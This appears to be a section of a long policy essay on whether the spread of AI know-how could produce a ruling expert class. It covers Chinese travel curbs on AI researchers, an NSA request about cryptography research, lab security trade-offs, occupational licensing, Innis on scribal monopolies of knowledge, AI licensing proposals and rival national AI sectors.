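China has also restricted travel by people with tacit skill in AI. The controls began at DeepSeek early in 2026, and by May the authorities had extended them to other private companies. Leading researchers had to hand over their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that those affected must get official approval before travelling abroad.

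In September the Chinese government extended its travel approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The rule does not ban travel outright. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rule affects.

A separate, published regulation took effect in China on 15 September. It lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the regulation targets illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. The government had already shown its concern in April, when it stopped Meta from acquiring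 Manus, an AI start-up in Singapore with Chinese roots.

Travel limits could stop an experienced engineer from taking a job abroad or revealing too much at a conference. But they apply only once the state considers somebody important, which gives ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before then. Bloomberg made this point in its report on the families, which InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* likewise warns that the measures could backfire. Chinese researchers already abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again. That would hurt a country trying to build its own expertise, since many earlier nuclear programmes relied on scientists who had trained abroad and come home. It is too early to tell whether more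 people are leaving or staying away.

China's efforts to control information may also conflict with its labs' need for it. InternetUA cites a September report by Gizmodo that the internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests on to Claude. Stopping such transfers would keep Chinese users' data in China but could deprive the two companies of a source of training examples.

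### The NSA's request about cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic systems.

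In their joint statement of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

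This dispute is about what a model has discovered, whereas most of the other measures protect knowledge of how to build one. Keeping a discovery secret can be useful even if the secrecy lasts only until followers find the same weaknesses, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. But defenders need to know what to repair, so keeping the findings within a very small team for too long would waste that time.

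### Would a lockdown pay for itself?

Supporters of much stricter security argue that if better methods are worth a threefold gain in compute each year, a country that triples the price of chips for its rivals but lets a year's worth of methods leak gives away about as much as it gains. They think only a few dozen people at a lab need the full details of any one breakthrough, which would make it practical to vet and monitor them closely. They also argue that a single lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security falls behind its competitors, but the country might be better off if all its labs accepted it.

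Trading firms that rely on mathematical models give the argument some support. An employee could reportedly explain enough in an hour to destroy a firm's advantage, yet the best firms stay ahead for years. However, a trading firm doesn't have to show anyone what its methods can do, whereas an AI lab sells access to its models, so rivals can see what is possible and train on the models' answers.

Secrecy has occasionally worked well. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and had no published result to compare it with. The German project turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. That project had other problems too, so Fermi's silence may not have decided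 the outcome. Bothe's mistake also shows how secrecy can hurt the labs that practice it, since outsiders can't correct results they never see.

If a lockdown to keep research secret slowed a lab's work by 10%, the lab would lose roughly 1.2 months of progress a year, or six months over five years. That is about as long as followers' entire lag behind released models. The lockdown would benefit the lab only if it delayed followers by more than six months over the same period.

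Whether tighter security would keep a lab further ahead depends on how its followers learn. It would hurt a company that relies on leaked recipes and former employees. But DeepSeek already had its own training method and solved many of R1's problems by experiment, so better security at OpenAI would probably not have stopped it. Stricter rules would also end many of the informal exchanges through which engineers at different companies solve routine problems. The evidence supports less burdensome measures, such as sharing sensitive work only with people who need it, but it does not show that security at level 4 or 5 would keep a lab further ahead.

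### Who would gain if secrecy worked

If labs kept control of the secrets themselves, a successful lockdown could help an expert class form. Fewer outsiders could learn from papers or former employees, and nearly everyone who wanted the newest skills would have to work at a lab. People who knew a complete recipe would be scarcer, so they could demand more from chip owners.

Most researchers would not be in that position, though. Somebody who knows a third of a method has less to offer a rival and would struggle to found a company with it. Compartments would weaken these employees and strengthen the executives who control access and the few research leaders who see several parts of the work. The result might be a small ruling group above many well-paid specialists.

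Under state control, experts would need a security clearance, which works somewhat like a professional licence. But the government issues the clearance and can withdraw it, so the profession wouldn't control its own membership. The most valuable researchers could then be rich and hard to replace but have less freedom than an ordinary engineer. Some researchers in China already need permission to go abroad, and at RAND's security level 5, researchers might live where they work. American nuclear weapons designers had scarce knowledge for decades, but it didn't give them the power to govern others.

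Officials would still depend on experts for advice, and secrecy would make that advice harder to check. If only a small team could see evidence of a serious cryptographic weakness, the government would have few other people to ask whether the team's warnings were correct, even if the NSA controlled the team's work.

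## Expert classes that lasted although their knowledge was public

Labs and governments guard their methods because they expect an advantage from exclusive knowledge, but an expert class may not need it. Little of what doctors and lawyers know is secret, and anyone can buy their textbooks, yet both occupations have stayed exclusive and well paid for generations.

### How licences replace secrets

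Doctors must earn a degree from an approved school, pass examinations and usually spend several years in a supervised hospital post. The number of posts therefore limits the number of doctors, however many people know medicine. Anyone may read the laws, and many countries let people represent themselves in court, but generally only a licensed lawyer may represent somebody else.

The diffusion argument starts from the claim that a class of AI experts would get its power from knowledge that few other people have. Doctors, however, owe much of their position to the right to practise medicine, which is restricted to a few people and can't be gained by reading a textbook. If AI experts acquired a similar right, they could keep their advantage even after their know-how became common.

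In *Why Do Some Occupations Pay More than Others?* (2002), the sociologist Kim Weeden measured how pay varied with such barriers across 488 American occupations. She examined five practices: licensing, requiring educational credentials, voluntary certification, representation by an association, and unionisation. These can raise pay by limiting the number of competitors, directing customers to members, increasing overall demand for the service, or signalling quality. Licensing and credentials were among the practices associated with higher pay.

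Part of that difference could be a reward for skill, since licensed people have usually studied for longer. But LSE's *college majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) reports that researchers in various high-income countries have found that licensing, credentials and collective bargaining go with higher pay even after allowing for workers' education and skills. Credentials give customers some information about quality, but they also let people already in an occupation control how many others may join.

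Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, used a national survey of American workers and found that 29% held a government licence. Licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages.

Government certification had a much smaller effect. A certificate confirms that its holder has certain skills but, unlike a licence, isn't required to do the work. The smaller effect suggests that the legal barrier accounts for a good part of the 18%, though governments license and certify different kinds of work, which may differ in pay for unrelated reasons.

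Higher pay doesn't make licensed workers a ruling class. Hairdressers, for example, need a licence in every American state. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages* shows that 21.6% of employed Americans, about 35 million people, have a licence. More than a third of them work outside management and the professions.

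Doctors and lawyers have more authority than that. A doctor can decide who gets a drug or who is fit to work, and judges in most countries have trained as lawyers. But a doctor's authority mostly ends outside medicine, and legislatures can change the rules under which doctors practise. Lawyers come closer to ruling because legal training leads to public offices with power over everyone. A judge's power comes from the office, so a citizen who knows the law equally well does not have it.

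### Innis on scribes and difficult scripts

In other cases, the difficulty of acquiring the knowledge seems to have mattered more. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued that ways of writing shape who holds power. In *Minerva's Owl* (1947), he claimed that a complex script becomes the possession of a special class and tends to support aristocracies. He called such control a monopoly of knowledge.

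Innis's main examples are Egypt and Mesopotamia. Writing cuneiform, the wedge-shaped script of Mesopotamia, meant pressing a reed into moist clay, which took skill and long training. Temples kept the records and managed large properties, and their priests became powerful enough to make central government unstable. In Egypt, priests and scribes used hieroglyphs and a script derived from them. Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, even claimed that a monopoly supported by a difficult script had resisted change and "brought the Egyptian empire to an end".

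Simpler scripts came from outside these centres. According to Innis, Semitic peoples in contact with Egypt borrowed its simplest signs before 1500 BC and abandoned the rest. The Phoenicians, who traded by sea, used 22 consonants, and the Greeks later turned some of the letters into vowels. Innis thought nobody in Greece could build a monopoly of knowledge around such a simple script. The outsiders broke the priests' monopoly by making mastery of hieroglyphs unnecessary for trade and government, rather than by mastering hieroglyphs themselves.

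But a simple alphabet did not prevent new monopolies. In medieval Europe the letters were easy to learn, but books were scarce, and monasteries did much of the copying. Christian scholars neglected pagan writing when they moved older texts from papyrus rolls to parchment books, so the copyists influenced which knowledge survived. According to Innis, paper, trade and the growth of cities weakened the monasteries, and guilds of copyists in the large cities then gained their own monopoly.

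Printing ended the guilds' control. It began in Germany, where the guilds had less influence, and high prices for handwritten books gave inventors a reason to look for a cheaper method. Once printers had reproduced the old manuscripts, they sought new readers by publishing in everyday languages rather than Latin. Translations of the Bible let people who knew no Latin dispute the Church's interpretations, and the resulting controversies led to Protestantism.

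Governments could still restrict printing after the skill had spread. In England, a law required printers to submit to licensing until 1695, and Innis notes that large numbers of newspapers appeared as soon as the law lapsed. Many printers evidently knew how to produce newspapers before they were free to.

In China, the scholars who administered the empire kept their position even after printing made the Confucian classics much easier to obtain. The Chinese script required four to five thousand characters for ordinary use, and Innis thought this supported the scholars. Printing let more people study the classics, but the state chose officials through examinations on those texts, and the number of posts was limited however many people studied.

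### Did a difficult script really create the monopoly?

Many historians reject so direct a link between script and power. Rochelle Altman's 2011 review of *Writing, Law, and Kingship in Old Babylonian Mesopotamia* summarises the case that Dominique Charpin, a specialist in ancient Mesopotamia, makes in that book. Cuneiform looks forbidding because modern lists combine signs from 3,000 years. A scribe needed only those in use at the time:

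| Type of writing | Signs needed |
|---|---|
| Merchants' texts in Cappadocia, 19th century BC | 68 |
| Ordinary texts in Old Babylonia | 82 |
| A set of texts on divination | 112 for syllables and 52 for whole words |
| English, for comparison | 52, counting capital and small letters separately |

Charpin also argues that reading extended well beyond professional scribes. One general wrote a letter asking for a scribe, so he could evidently write without one. A king of Mari, a city on the Euphrates, expected some people along a procession route to be able to read an inscription. Many specialists still believe that only professionals could read and write.

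Merchants are the best-documented exception. Letters make up nearly 40% of the tablets found at Kaneš, an Assyrian trading centre in what is now Turkey. CSMC's *Informal Education Tailored to the Needs of Trade* (2025) explains that the merchants used a limited set of signs, which made writing accessible to more people, including many women. This supports part of Innis's account, since a simpler form of writing spread further. But it weakens his account of cuneiform, because people outside the temples simplified the script without adopting an alphabet.

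Specialists could still keep an advantage in such a society. Altman doubts Charpin's view that students generally trained in both ordinary writing and divination, because divination required so many more signs. A merchant could run a business with 68 signs and still depend on an expert to interpret an omen. People who adapt open-weight models similarly depend on the companies that train them.

Modern Japan is the simplest counterexample, since it shows that a difficult skill need not stay with a small class if a society pays to teach it. Japan's script is among the most difficult in use, but the country teaches nearly every child to read, and Charpin notes that literacy is higher there than in France. Maiocchi (2019) observes in *Writing in Early Mesopotamia* that the script has not held back Japan's technology or social achievements.

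Cause and effect may also run the other way. Innis himself wrote that religion's conservative influence helped preserve picture-writing in Egypt. If powerful priests kept the script difficult, then the difficulty protected power that they already had from temples, land and religious office. Cohen raised the same objection against Parkin.

The history gives only limited support to the idea that scarce knowledge creates a ruling class. Scarcity probably helped scribes and priests, but they also controlled schools, temples or government posts. Chinese scholars kept their posts even when the books became common.

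### What could play the part of a medical licence in AI?

AI researchers have almost none of the protections that Weeden studied:

| Practice | Doctors | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required to practise | None |
| Educational credential | Approved medical degree required | A doctorate helps, but no law requires one |
| Voluntary certification | Common for specialists | Exists, but labs do not depend on it |
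| Association | Often influences training and standards | Scientific societies do not control who may work |
| Union | In some countries | Rare |

Yet the best-paid researchers earn far more than most doctors. Their skill is scarce and the labs are rich, so for now the researchers don't need licensing to keep competitors out. That could change if the skill became common. The guilds Weber described restricted entry when they had something to protect, and experienced AI researchers would gain most from compulsory qualifications when newcomers began to match their skill.

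In September 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation to license AI development. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and could audit applicants. A company would have to manage risks, test its models before release, control its use of data and report harmful incidents.

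Under the senators' proposal, the licence would go to the company. A researcher who resigned could not take it along, and the company could replace the researcher without losing it. A medical licence, by contrast, belongs to the doctor, who can leave one hospital and practise at another. So the proposal would do more to protect established companies than to create a licensed profession.

The protection would depend partly on cost. If a licence required $20 million a year in testing and paperwork, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, but it would take a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. A government could reduce this effect by paying for the tests or exempting smaller projects.

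An exemption based on training compute would weaken as methods improved. Suppose the law required a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, three years bring 4.5 halvings, and the same performance needs only:

10^26 / 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the law originally covered without needing a licence. The government could lower the limit, but many more companies and universities would then need a licence. The spread of know-how would gradually make a fixed limit less effective, whereas lowering the limit with each improvement could keep outsiders excluded even if they knew every method.

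If AI companies have to be licensed, individual engineers might later need licences too. In American nuclear power, both the company that runs a reactor and the operators at its controls need them. A similar rule for AI might require a licensed engineer to supervise every large training run. If experienced researchers wrote the examination and decided what counted as suitable practice, they would gain control over entry that they do not have now. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, which would make such control harder to gain. But the body would still need people who understand frontier training, and most of them learned it at the labs.

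This is a reason to design licences carefully, but not a decisive reason to reject them. Medical licensing protects doctors from competition, but it also protects patients from incompetent doctors. A licence could likewise keep a reckless company from training a dangerous model, and that benefit might be worth some loss of competition.

Security clearances and jobs at large labs can exclude people too, but they give the expert less independence than a medical licence does:

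| Barrier | Who holds it | Who grants it | What happens when the expert resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licence | The doctor | A licensing authority, often with doctors on its board | The doctor can practise elsewhere |
| Proposed AI licence | The company | An independent public body | The company keeps it |
| Security clearance | The employee | The government, normally at an employer's request | Access ends unless a new employer needs it |
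| Post with access to a large cluster | The employee | The lab | Access ends |

Such posts are the only one of these barriers that already affects many AI researchers. Like hospital posts for young doctors, they provide practice that nobody can get from books. A researcher who has helped train one frontier model is also a safer choice for the next lab, so the experience serves as an informal credential. But no board sets a standard that a rejected applicant could meet, and the number of posts depends on employers and who owns the chips. A lab can create hundreds of posts in a year, as several have done recently, or close them just as quickly.

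AI researchers could therefore keep their advantages after their know-how spreads, but they currently lack the means that doctors and lawyers use to do so. The barriers that look most likely would mainly strengthen companies and governments. Researchers would become an expert class only if they controlled those institutions or won a personal licence whose terms they set themselves.

### Several closed groups instead of none

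Even if no single worldwide class of experts forms, the spread of know-how could produce several local ones. Suppose it reaches a few companies in each of two countries, and each government licenses its own companies, keeps foreign models out and relies on domestic experts for advice. Each group may then dominate the people in its own country without dominating the other group. A citizen of either country still faces only one group, though from outside this looks like diffusion because the number of groups that can build frontier models has doubled.

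According to Innis, Egypt and Babylonia each had powerful priests, and the Assyrian and Persian empires struggled to govern both. He reports that the Persians partly solved this problem by letting conquered peoples keep their gods and religions. A strong priesthood in Babylon did not free Egyptians from the priests in Egypt.

American and Chinese labs may compete fiercely without giving a citizen of either country anyone to turn to. The opposing view is that rival elites limit each other. James Madison made a classic case for it in 1788, arguing that each branch of the American government should have the means and the motive to resist the others. But those branches governed the same people, so a citizen whom one branch treated unfairly could turn to another.

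Rivalry between governments helps people when they can use what is produced across the border. In the sixteenth century the French authorities suppressed heretical books, so printers moved to Switzerland and the Netherlands and had their books smuggled back to French readers. Innis also thought that printers could evade the authorities more easily in the divided German states than in centralised France.

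A customer's alternatives limit what a leading lab can demand. Suppose a country's leading lab offers a service worth 100 units to a customer, a foreign lab offers one worth 90, and an open-weight model is worth 70. Switching to either alternative costs 5. The most the leading lab can demand, in money or in obedience to its terms, is 100 minus what the customer's best alternative is worth after the switching cost.

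| Situation | Best alternative, after switching costs | Most the leading lab can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign and open-weight models available | 85 (foreign) | 15 |
| Border controls raise the cost of using the foreign model to 80 | 65 (open-weight) | 35 |
| The same controls, and no open-weight model | 10 (foreign) | 90 |

The foreign lab is equally capable in all three cases, but the customer can reach it in only some of them. The open-weight model is much weaker than either lab's, but it prevents most of the increase in the leading lab's power when the border closes. It would prevent less of that increase if the leading lab improved quickly while the open-weight model did not.

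Rivalry can also strengthen each group at home. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to give its labs money, legal protection and exemptions from ordinary rules, and to treat criticism of them as helping the enemy. In the second century BC, the Greek kings of Pergamum, in what is now Turkey, built up a library to rival that of the Greek kings of Egypt. According to Innis, a ban on papyrus exports drove Pergamum to use parchment on a large scale. The rivalry produced more scholarship and a new writing material, but both libraries served their kings.

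In late 2026, the United States and China each have several rival AI companies rather than a single closed group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same American customers, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete in China. Customers in each country can change supplier, and companies outside China can download several of the best Chinese models. Rivalry therefore limits these companies today, mainly because several of them serve the same customers and some publish their models' weights.

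The danger of several closed groups of experts would grow if governments each licensed only one or two companies, blocked foreign models and discouraged open-weight releases. Know-how could still be as widely spread among the world's labs as it is now. The many countries with no frontier lab are better off with two foreign suppliers than one, because they can bargain with both. But their citizens could not vote in either supplier's home country, and few of them could realistically join the experts there.
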